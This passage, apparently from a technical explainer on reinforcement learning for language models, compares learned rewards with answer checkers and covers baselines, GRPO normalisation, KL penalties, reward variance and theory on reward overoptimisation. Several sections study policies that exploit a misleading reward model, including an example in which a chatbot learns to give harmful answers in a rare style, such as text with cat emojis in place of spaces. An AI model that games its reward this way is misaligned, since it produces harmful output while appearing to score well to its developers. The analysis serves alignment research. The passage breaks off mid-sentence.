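Swamy and colleagues also tried to test whether extra samples help the optimiser. They nearly tripled the set of prompts for online training, and the result hardly changed. This is evidence against a benefit from quantity alone. It is weaker evidence about freshness, because the added samples were all of the same kind as those the online run already had.

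The gap may also come from the KL penalty, because online training can measure the policy's drift on its own samples, while offline methods control it only indirectly. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But they note that adding an explicit penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap in earlier studies, and that their own runs used the same regulariser for online and offline training.

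Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn the simpler task, and reinforcement learning then searches among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO has to use the same number of comparisons to find a policy that writes good summaries among all possible policies. They supported this explanation by showing that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A checker avoids this problem because it gives the developer a way to judge outputs before training starts.

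If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In one, summaries were limited to two words, and online training added about 1 percentage point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging by this measure requires the reference summary, and a model that had it could simply copy it. Online training added nothing, although a second pass of offline DPO showed that there was still room to improve.

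The two-word test is not decisive, because poor coverage would predict the same result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L test is harder to explain through coverage, because its summaries were of normal length. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to identify the good writer directly. The gap stayed roughly constant at every dataset size the team tried, which they take as a sign that summarisation would need many more comparisons than their dataset contains.

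## What a learned reward changes inside one optimisation step

When both kinds of training sample from the current policy, the main remaining difference is the source of the score. In code, this difference can be very small. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an answer checker in some runs and a published reward model in others, keeping the PPO objective, batch size, clipping range and learning rates the same. In every run, an update samples responses, scores them, turns the scores into advantages and changes the policy's parameters. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty. With a frozen reward model, one can compare the two cases at each of these steps.

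### The reward call

The checker in these runs reads only the last boxed answer in a response, so a correct solution with a badly formatted answer gets 0. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, 1.8 percent of the untrained model's responses had this fault.

A learned reward requires running a second neural network, the reward model, which here has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the policy. Its input is the prompt and the whole response, without a reference answer. Whether the reward is known or learned, the training program attaches a single number to the last token of the response and treats that number as a constant when it computes the gradient.

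A learned reward takes more memory and compute. Lambert counts four language models in RLHF with PPO: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model, and the value network that estimates expected reward. In RLVR, a checker replaces the reward model. GRPO needs no value network, and a recipe without a KL penalty needs no reference model, so the smallest RLVR set-up only has to hold the policy in memory.

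### The zero point and the baseline

Because comparisons leave the zero point of each prompt's scores open, one can add any offset $c(x)$ to a learned reward without changing how well it fits. Richer labels don't change this. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, gives the loss that Meta used for its Llama 2 models, for which annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was:

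$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ comes from these ratings and asks for a wider gap where the preference was stronger, but $c(x)$ still cancels.

The offset has no effect on the expected gradient, but it has a large effect on the estimate from a finite batch. Take the earlier example, in which the right answer A has a probability of 0.60, and estimate the gradient on A's logit from a single sample:

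| Reward for a right / wrong answer | Baseline subtracted | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | None | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 101 / 100 | None | 0.24 | 49 |
| Either of these | The average reward | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With an offset of 100 and no baseline, reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about 42,000 samples. Subtracting the average reward removes the offset, and even without an offset it halves the noise. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, gives the average reward as the baseline with the least variance. This is a good rule of thumb but not exact, since in this example a baseline of 0.4 would remove all the noise on A's logit.

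The baseline has to be specific to the prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 5 and 6, and two responses to another −3 and −2. If the baseline is the batch average of 1.5, the update makes both responses to the first prompt more probable and both responses to the second less probable, although the comparisons used to train the reward model contain no evidence that responses to one prompt should score higher than responses to the other. With a separate baseline for each prompt, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 in both pairs. A checker's scores also average higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, but the averages can't differ by more than 1.

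PPO predicts this baseline with a value network, so with a learned reward the network has to learn each prompt's arbitrary offset as well as the quality of the responses. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average score of the others. GRPO compares each response with the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Lambert shows that without this division, GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor.

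### Scale and group normalisation

In the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine the size of the reward gaps, because a gap of one point corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. But these odds measure how consistently labellers prefer a response, which can differ from how much better it is. A small improvement that every labeller notices can produce a wider gap than a large improvement on which they disagree.

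The scale of the reward matters because the objective subtracts a KL penalty from it. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Developers therefore often normalise the scores of a reward model. For example, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought all its reward models to a common scale before comparing them.

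GRPO normalises again within each group of responses to the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The table shows what this does to groups of four.

| Scores in the group | Source | Minus the mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Reward model | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | Reward model | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
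| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Checker | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Checker | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0 | Checker | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two groups produce the same update, even though a gap of 3 points predicts that people will prefer the best response to the worst 95 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.03 predicts 50.7 percent. GRPO's division removes the information that separates a clear preference from a negligible one. If the gaps of 0.01 come from errors in the reward model, those errors change the policy as much as clear preferences would.

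A checker has the opposite problem, because its scores often agree exactly. Every advantage is then zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of $N$ responses contains both right and wrong answers:

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. With eight responses this is 99 percent at $p=0.5$, 57 percent at $p=0.9$ and 8 percent at $p=0.99$. More and more prompts therefore stop contributing as the policy improves. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) notes that this shrinks the gradient of the whole batch and makes it more sensitive to noise.

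The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), an RLVR recipe that several later papers build on. The training program samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. Thinking Machines, which offers the training service Tinker, includes a similar filter in its tools. Such a filter would remove almost nothing with a learned reward, because two different responses rarely get exactly the same score. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to rubrics with continuous scores by using the spread of scores within a group.

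Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much weight a checker's mixed groups get, depending on the difficulty of the prompt. If one answer in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, while if four succeed, each gets 1. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division because dividing favours prompts on which nearly all answers agree. But those prompts include the hardest ones, where a single correct sample may be the most useful in the batch, and omitting the division reduces their weight too. With a reward model, the division can also turn a meaningless difference in scores into a large update.

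### The two purposes of the KL penalty

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy serves two purposes. The first is to protect the model's existing abilities, and it applies whether the reward is known or learned. The reward covers only the training prompts and only what the checker or reward model measures, so an update that raises the reward can damage skills that no prompt in the batch tests.

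The second purpose exists only with a learned reward. The reward model's scores are most reliable on responses similar to those people compared to produce its training data. In the standard recipe, many of these responses come from the reference policy or a closely related model, so a policy that stays near the reference also stays near the reward model's data. A published reward model's training responses may come from entirely different systems, in which case staying near the reference policy does not guarantee reliable scores.

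Where the penalty enters the calculation also matters. PPO and RLOO usually subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss separately, after normalising the scores. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.05 and that, in the earlier group with scores from 2.00 to 2.03, the log-probability ratio to the reference is higher by 1 for the highest-scoring response than for the lowest-scoring one. Subtracting the penalty from the scores takes 0.05 more from the highest-scoring response, which outweighs its lead of 0.03. GRPO first divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the score gaps by about 89, so the same penalty has almost no influence on which response gains probability.

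$\beta$ is hard to choose when the scale of the reward is partly arbitrary. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models instead set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$. At each step, the controller computes the fraction by which the measured divergence is above or below the target, caps it at 0.2 in either direction, and raises or lowers $\beta$ by a tenth of the result. If the divergence is 50 percent above the target, the capped fraction is 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. $\beta$ keeps rising until the divergence comes back towards the target, whatever the reward's units. Most later recipes went back to a small fixed $\beta$, such as 0.05, or dropped the KL penalty.

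### Why many RLVR recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO*'s objective has no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to produce very long reasoning, follows *DAPO* in omitting it. Tinker's default KL coefficient is 0. Lambert lists more examples from 2026: the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

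The main reason for dropping the KL penalty is that a checker applies the same rule to a response however far the policy has moved, so the policy doesn't have to stay near the data used to train a reward model. The penalty also discourages any large change in how the policy writes, including the longer reasoning that developers hope to produce, and it requires a forward pass through the reference model for every response.

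The first purpose remains, but sampling from the policy already partly serves it. Lambert summarises experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty. How far a policy moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot of its older tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. When they varied the factors separately, policy-generated data accounted for the whole difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

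This protection is only partial. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers tested a small penalty. It made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they used $\beta=0$ in the final version. Training instabilities grew when episodes had more than 10 turns and were absent below 5. For runs like these, Lambert considers drift from the reference policy less of a problem than drift between the policy being updated and the copy that generated the samples. The newer safeguards he describes exclude tokens whose probabilities under those two policies differ too much. They would be just as necessary with a learned reward, because the mismatch comes from long episodes and delayed updates.

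The policy may also lose diversity. Plyusov and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with RLVR can do worse than their starting models when each gets many attempts at a problem. They trace part of this to the limited number of samples per prompt. Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt are correct, and a rare but correct method accounts for 5 percent of all responses. A group of samples produces an update when it contains both correct and incorrect responses. The chance that a group does so but has no example of the rare method is 45 percent with 2 samples, 66 percent with 8 and 19 percent with 32. An update from such a group strengthens the common methods and can make the rare one less likely, even while total accuracy rises.

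Their remedy is to give less weight to groups in which most answers are already right. With eight samples per prompt, this raised the share of maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. It required no extra samples, so part of the lost diversity can be recovered without pulling the whole policy back towards its starting point.

Restoring the standard penalty might not help much. Suppose the reference policy uses two correct methods equally often and training eliminates one of them. The standard penalty uses a divergence averaged over the current policy's responses, which in this case is only $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The divergence in the other direction is averaged over the reference policy's responses, and it is infinite because the current policy would never write half of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) therefore proposes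 penalties that include samples from the reference policy to counter the loss of diversity in RLVR.

Developers can also omit the penalty when the reward is learned. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 in all their runs, including those with a reward model, and the policies still improved on chat benchmarks scored by a different model. But each run lasted only 60 rounds of sampling, so these results are weak evidence about longer training.

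### Reading the reward curve

With a checker that returns 0 or 1, the average reward is the success rate, so a rise on a fixed set of prompts means that the policy solves more of them. Dynamic sampling keeps only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, so the batch average no longer measures accuracy on the whole set. The developer can still measure accuracy by running the same checker on separate prompts.

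Even in RLVR, the reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which this happened over 1,302 steps. A computed reward that adds up several terms can rise through any of them, and correctness may be only one. In such cases, Verma advises first checking each component of the reward and then auditing the model's behaviour.

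With a learned reward, only changes in the level of the reward curve are informative, because the zero point is arbitrary. A change predicts how often people would choose the new responses over the old ones. But the policy has been trained to maximise this predicted preference, so the curve can rise either because the responses improved or because the reward model mistakenly scores them too highly.

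An independent check of a policy needs a different judge from the reward model used to train it. Razin and colleagues scored their policies with the same reward model on both training and test prompts and got nearly identical results. The policies had not memorised the training prompts, but any error in the reward model would affect both measurements.

People can judge the current policy by comparing its responses with those of the reference policy. Researchers often use a gold reward model instead of people, and Razin and colleagues used a published one called ArmoRM. Yin and colleagues used chat benchmarks judged by a language model from a different developer than their reward model. They ran a second judge as a check, although agreement between two judges is weak evidence if they share a bias. They also looked at response length, because a judge and a reward model may both score long answers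 higher.

These checks are slower than reading a reward curve, so developers run them at intervals on saved versions of the policy, keep the best version and stop when later ones get worse. Razin and colleagues note that RLHF runs commonly make only a few passes over the prompts, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward can eventually fall. Their main runs made six passes. Developers also watch the KL divergence. According to Lambert, a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model, while a moderate rise is normal, even in a healthy RLVR run without a KL penalty.

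### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. But reinforcement learning can improve the policy only if the policy's own responses get different scores, which accuracy does not measure. Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores differ with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses.

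With a checker, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which equals the gradient on A's logit in the three-answer example. For a given policy, a developer can change this variance only by choosing different prompts. With a learned reward, the developer can also change it by choosing a different reward model.

Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, and the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, as before. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −1, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. Both sets of scores span about one point, but in the first, nearly all of that range lies between C, which the policy rarely produces, and the other two answers. The gradient on A's logit is 0.0084 with the first model and 0.237 with the second, so the less accurate model initially raises A's logit about 28 times as fast.

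Razin and colleagues prove general versions of this. They show that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise any reward by a set amount, including the true reward, grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if the model gives a very high score to one good response. This second result, about accuracy, assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and both results assume exact gradients. *MMR1* gives a complementary lower bound on the expected improvement for REINFORCE, which is proportional to the reward variance.

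To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to pairs of responses ranked by those scores. The five differed in the share of pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked responses in the same order but put their scores closer together.

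| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses, % | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Reward model, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Reward model, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

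Training with the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. Training with a learned reward worked better than training with the true reward, but only for the first couple of passes over the prompts. With enough training, the learned reward's benefit levelled off sooner, and the true reward could then decline.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. Razin and colleagues point out that the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because they tested only a handful of reward functions and had built one of them to be accurate but have low variance.

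A second experiment used four published reward models to train several language models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but that rise didn't carry over to the true reward. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a developer needs to measure both accuracy and variance on responses from the policy that will be trained.

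GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should remove part of the handicap of a flat reward. The division stretches a narrow spread of scores to the usual width, but it also stretches errors by the same factor. Razin and colleagues found that their conclusions hold for GRPO as well as for RLOO, the method they used in their main experiments.

### Differences that come from language models

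Some features of RLHF come from applying reinforcement learning to language models, although they look like consequences of the learned reward. The reward model is only one of the changes Lambert lists between standard reinforcement learning and RLHF. We can separate the effects of the learned reward from those of using a language model by adding RLVR and the 2017 experiments on games to the comparison.

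| | Games with a known score | Games with a learned reward (2017) | RLVR | RLHF on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | Random | Pretrained | Pretrained |
| Actions affect the next state | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Reward | Per step | Per step | Per response | Per response |
| Zero point of the reward | Set by the rule | Not set by the comparisons | Set by the rule | Not set by the comparisons |

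The differences in the last row come from the source of the reward, while those in the other rows come from the type of system. A reference policy is used because training starts from a pretrained model, whereas an agent that starts with random actions has no abilities worth protecting.

Giving one reward to a whole response makes it hard to tell which tokens contributed to it. GRPO and RLOO assign the same advantage to every token, so a mistake in the middle of a correct solution is reinforced as much as the key step. PPO's value network can give each token its own advantage, but *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that these estimates can be very noisy, especially for the early tokens of a response. Early in training, the network's predictions often correlate weakly with the final score, so subtracting them removes little of the variance. The paper is about RLHF, but the argument applies equally to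 a checker that scores only the final answer.

The lack of state transitions also explains why the offset of a learned reward does little harm in language models. Every response gets one score, so a baseline for each prompt removes this offset. In a game, the agent's actions may determine how long an episode lasts. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant of 0.1 added to the reward at every step, but this constant adds 10 points to an episode of 100 steps and only 5 to one of 50. It therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the game, and no baseline that depends only on the starting state can remove that incentive.

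## Why a reward accurate on its training data can mislead the policy

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from a policy that is learning to produce whatever scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the policy update makes it more probable in either case.

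One cause is *distribution shift*, in which the policy changes and its responses stop resembling the ones that people compared. Selecting high-scoring responses also favours overrated ones, even without any shift. Suppose a policy can give 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring response will then be overrated by about 2.5 points on average.

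For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that a learned reward should be judged by how much true reward the policy loses by choosing the responses it ranks highest, not by its average error on the recorded comparisons.

### A rare answer with the wrong score

In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives probability 0.60 to A, 0.39 to B and 0.01 to C. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Suppose the learned reward is right about A and B but gives C a score of 3. Its average absolute error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

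A test on new comparisons would hardly reveal the mistake. The model correctly ranks 97.5 percent of the pairs in which one answer is truly better, and its predictions of how often people choose each answer are off by about 1 percentage point on average.

The table applies the earlier formula for the optimal policy, which weights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, to progressively weaker KL penalties.

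| | Share of C | Learned reward | True reward | True reward if trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $\beta=1$ | 9% | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 46% | 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 98% | 2.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Weakening the penalty always improves a policy trained on the true reward. For a policy trained on the learned reward, the true reward peaks at 0.73 when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is about 1. If $\beta$ is below about 0.57, the policy ends up worse than it started. The learned reward keeps rising as $\beta$ decreases, so the training curve doesn't show the drop in true reward.

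An equally large error in the other direction would do no harm. If the model scored C at −3, the average error would still be 0.03, but the policy at $\beta=0.25$ would reach a true reward of 0.99.

The KL penalty discourages rare answers, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. C becomes more likely than A once its lead in score exceeds $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of A's reference probability to C's. Here the ratio is 60 and its logarithm is about 4.1, so a lead of 2 points is enough when $\beta$ is below 0.49. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the logarithm would be only 13.3. At $\beta=0.05$, C would then need a lead of 0.67 points, and the average error would be less than 2 in a million.

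Such an error can easily come from a small dataset. If developers draw 50 pairs from the reference policy, about one pair compares C with a different answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller picks C in about 36 percent of such comparisons. If the dataset has only one such comparison and the labeller picks C, C's score keeps rising until training stops.

### How low the error has to be

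Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model that has low error on its data but produces a policy with large regret. They define regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

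Here $J$ is the expected return under the true reward. In the example, the regret is 0 for always answering A, 1 for always answering C, and 0.40 for the reference policy.

The paper asks which data distributions rule out a mismatch. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper sets out the definition. Let $D$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the reward model's data (for a language model, prompts with responses). Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, and fix an allowed error $\epsilon$ and an allowed regret $L$. Then $D$ is *safe* if every reward model with

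$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\right]\le\epsilon$$

leads only to policies with regret below $L$, assuming that training finds a policy that is optimal for $\hat R$. The range of $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. Because the definition covers every reward model within the allowed error, a single bad one makes $D$ unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

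The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows that if $D$ gives every state-action pair positive probability, then for any allowed regret above zero, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes $D$ safe. As the average error approaches zero, the learned reward must approach the true reward on every pair, and eventually the two have the same optimal policies.

In the three-answer example, any reward model with an average error below 0.01 still ranks A first. Raising C's score from 0 to 1 makes a wrong answer score as high as A with the least added error. Since C makes up 1 percent of the data, this change adds 0.01 to the average error.

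The rarest answer sets the threshold in general too. Proposition 3.2 proves that $D$ is safe if

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{(s,a)}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the range of $J$ is the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies. This gap is at most $\mathrm{range}\,R/(1-\gamma)$, so the first two factors together are at most $1/\sqrt2$. Suppose the least likely pair has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, the error then has to be below about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and his co-authors also show that the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a better proof could not relax it much.

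An assumed probability of one in a million is high for a language model's response. A response of only 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, is already about that rare, and most possible responses are far rarer.

### What a realistic error allows

Since developers cannot get the error that low, Fluri and colleagues also consider the case where $\epsilon$ is fixed in advance. By their Proposition 3.3, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and visits only state-action pairs whose total probability in the data is below $\epsilon$.

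The proof constructs a misleading reward model that gives the highest possible true reward on the pairs the bad policy visits and matches the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy is then optimal for this model. The model's error is at most the full reward range on those pairs and zero elsewhere, so its average error stays below $\epsilon$. In the three-answer example, the bad policy always answers C, and the data are unsafe for any allowed error of 0.01 or more.

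Fluri's summary illustrates this with a chatbot. Developers train its reward model to penalise helpful answers to dangerous questions and to reward refusals. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the comparisons. The reward model could score one of these rare styles highly with hardly any increase in its training error, and the policy could then learn to give harmful answers in that style.

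Collecting different data may not help. Suppose the allowed error is $\epsilon$ and there are at least $1/\epsilon$ policies with regret of at least $L$, no two of which ever visit the same state-action pair. By Corollary 3.4, every possible data distribution is then unsafe. The probabilities of the regions these policies visit add up to at most 1, so no dataset can cover every region well. With an allowed error of 0.03, 34 such policies are enough. Fluri and his co-authors think this condition is not unusual, since one could assign a separate policy to each style of harmful answer.

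Better data do help when there are only a few possible answers. Theorem 3.5 shows that, without a penalty, the safe distributions are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear constraints. In the three-answer example, the constraints require each answer to make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the data. At $\epsilon=0.03$, the reference policy's data violate only the constraint on C, and raising C's share from 1 to 4 percent would satisfy it. But the constraints depend on the true reward, so in practice developers cannot compute them or know which rare answers to add.

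The definition uses error in reward, while developers measure how well a model predicts comparisons. The negative results still apply, because Fluri and his co-authors show that a small error in reward implies a small loss under many common training objectives. A reward model that has a small error but misleads the policy would therefore also score well on those objectives.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy raises the error needed to mislead the policy. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the reward model has to score C at about 7.3 to bring the true reward down to 0.10. The average error is then 0.07, whereas without a penalty an error of 0.01 is enough to make always answering C optimal.

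Similarly, in the general case, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that a sufficiently accurate reward model produces a policy better than the reference if the data cover every pair and the reference is not already optimal for the penalised objective. But Theorem 4.2 shows that, for any fixed penalty strength, the data are unsafe if they give too little probability to the pairs that a worst-case policy visits.

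Theorem 6.1 applies this to RLHF with Bradley–Terry comparisons, a KL penalty and responses drawn from the reference policy. The data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to generate. Language models probably meet this condition, because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

### When unlimited data do not help

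A guarantee that applies when error is very low is useful only if developers can get the error that low. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case where they cannot, even with unlimited comparisons.

Let $\mathcal L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons between responses drawn from policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy $\pi^1$, fitting finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal L^{\pi^1}$. Later in training the policy is $\pi^i$, and the best parameters for scoring its responses are the $\theta^*$ that minimise $\mathcal L^{\pi^i}$. By definition,

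$$\mathcal L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\ge\mathcal L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two are typically equal only before the first update. Statisticians call an estimate *inconsistent* if it does not approach the right value as the data grow. Here the fitted parameters approach $\theta^\circ$ instead of $\theta^*$. The policy gradient computed from them is then generally inconsistent as well, and training may never reach the best policy.

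This can happen with a reward model that can only give a fixed number of points per line. Suppose B is one line long, A two and C three. In the reference policy's comparisons, nearly every informative pair is A against B, and people usually prefer A, the longer answer. With unlimited comparisons, the best fit is 0.89 points per line. That is close to the true gap of 1 between A and B, but it also puts C 0.89 points above A.

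Training on this reward at $\beta=0.25$ gives a policy that answers A 63 percent of the time and C 36 percent. If people now compared this policy's answers, about 95 percent of the pairs with different answers would be A against C, and people would usually prefer the shorter one. Refitting the reward to these comparisons would change the sign of its single parameter, to −0.87 points per line. The refitted reward would rank A and C correctly but wrongly put B above A. No value of the parameter ranks all three answers correctly, so the best fit depends on which answers the policy gives.

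The argument assumes that no parameters reproduce the true reward. If some did, they would minimise the loss on every policy's responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows this by splitting the expected loss into two parts. One measures the randomness in people's choices, which no model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is zero for the true reward whatever pairs people compare. With unlimited data from a policy that gives every response some probability, the fit would then be right everywhere, up to an offset for each prompt. In the example, a model with a separate score for each answer could reproduce the true reward.

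It is hard to say how far the assumption holds for a network with billions of parameters. A larger network can represent more reward functions, but no network can fit people's choices if a single score cannot describe them, for instance if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In practice the data are also limited, which causes similar errors even in a model that could represent the true reward.

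Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a policy that picks points on a plane. The true reward is a surface with many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The model was accurate near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then declined. To address this, they refit the model with more weight on old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's.

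### What the worst case leaves out

Fluri and colleagues show that a misleading reward model exists, but not that training will find one. They treat both reward fitting and policy training as black boxes. They expect reward models to generalise better than worst-case theory suggests, as neural networks often do. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

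A reward network scores rare responses partly from features they share with common ones. If the network has learned to penalise harmful answers in a dozen languages, it may well penalise them in a thirteenth. But relying on shared features causes errors when the feature is something like length, which correlates with quality only in the training data.

An overrated response can mislead the policy only if the policy samples it. If a response has a probability of one in a million, a group of eight samples has about an eight in a million chance of including it, so training might never encounter an isolated error, even if the optimal policy would exploit it. Errors that increase gradually are probably more dangerous. If the reward model scores a response slightly higher for every extra line, each update can move the policy a little further towards long answers.

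The frequency of extreme errors in the learned reward also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish between light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, and heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward despite a KL penalty, without earning more true reward than the starting model.

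Suppose the reference policy writes a response overrated by at least $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$. Responses overrated by 10,000 points then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes them 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 100 points of learned reward at a KL divergence of only 0.22. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same policy would have a divergence of about 500,000.

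Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails, though they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and future rewards may have them. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. This result can only apply where the true reward has no upper limit. In the three-answer example the error is bounded, but a weak penalty is still disastrous because no answer is good enough to match C's score.

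### Coverage and pessimism

Theory also offers guarantees that don't require the learned reward to have low error everywhere. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that much overoptimisation happens because existing algorithms use the comparisons badly, rather than because the comparisons contain too little information, since an algorithm can also learn from the data which responses people have hardly compared.

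Their measure of how well the data cover a policy is the *coverage coefficient*

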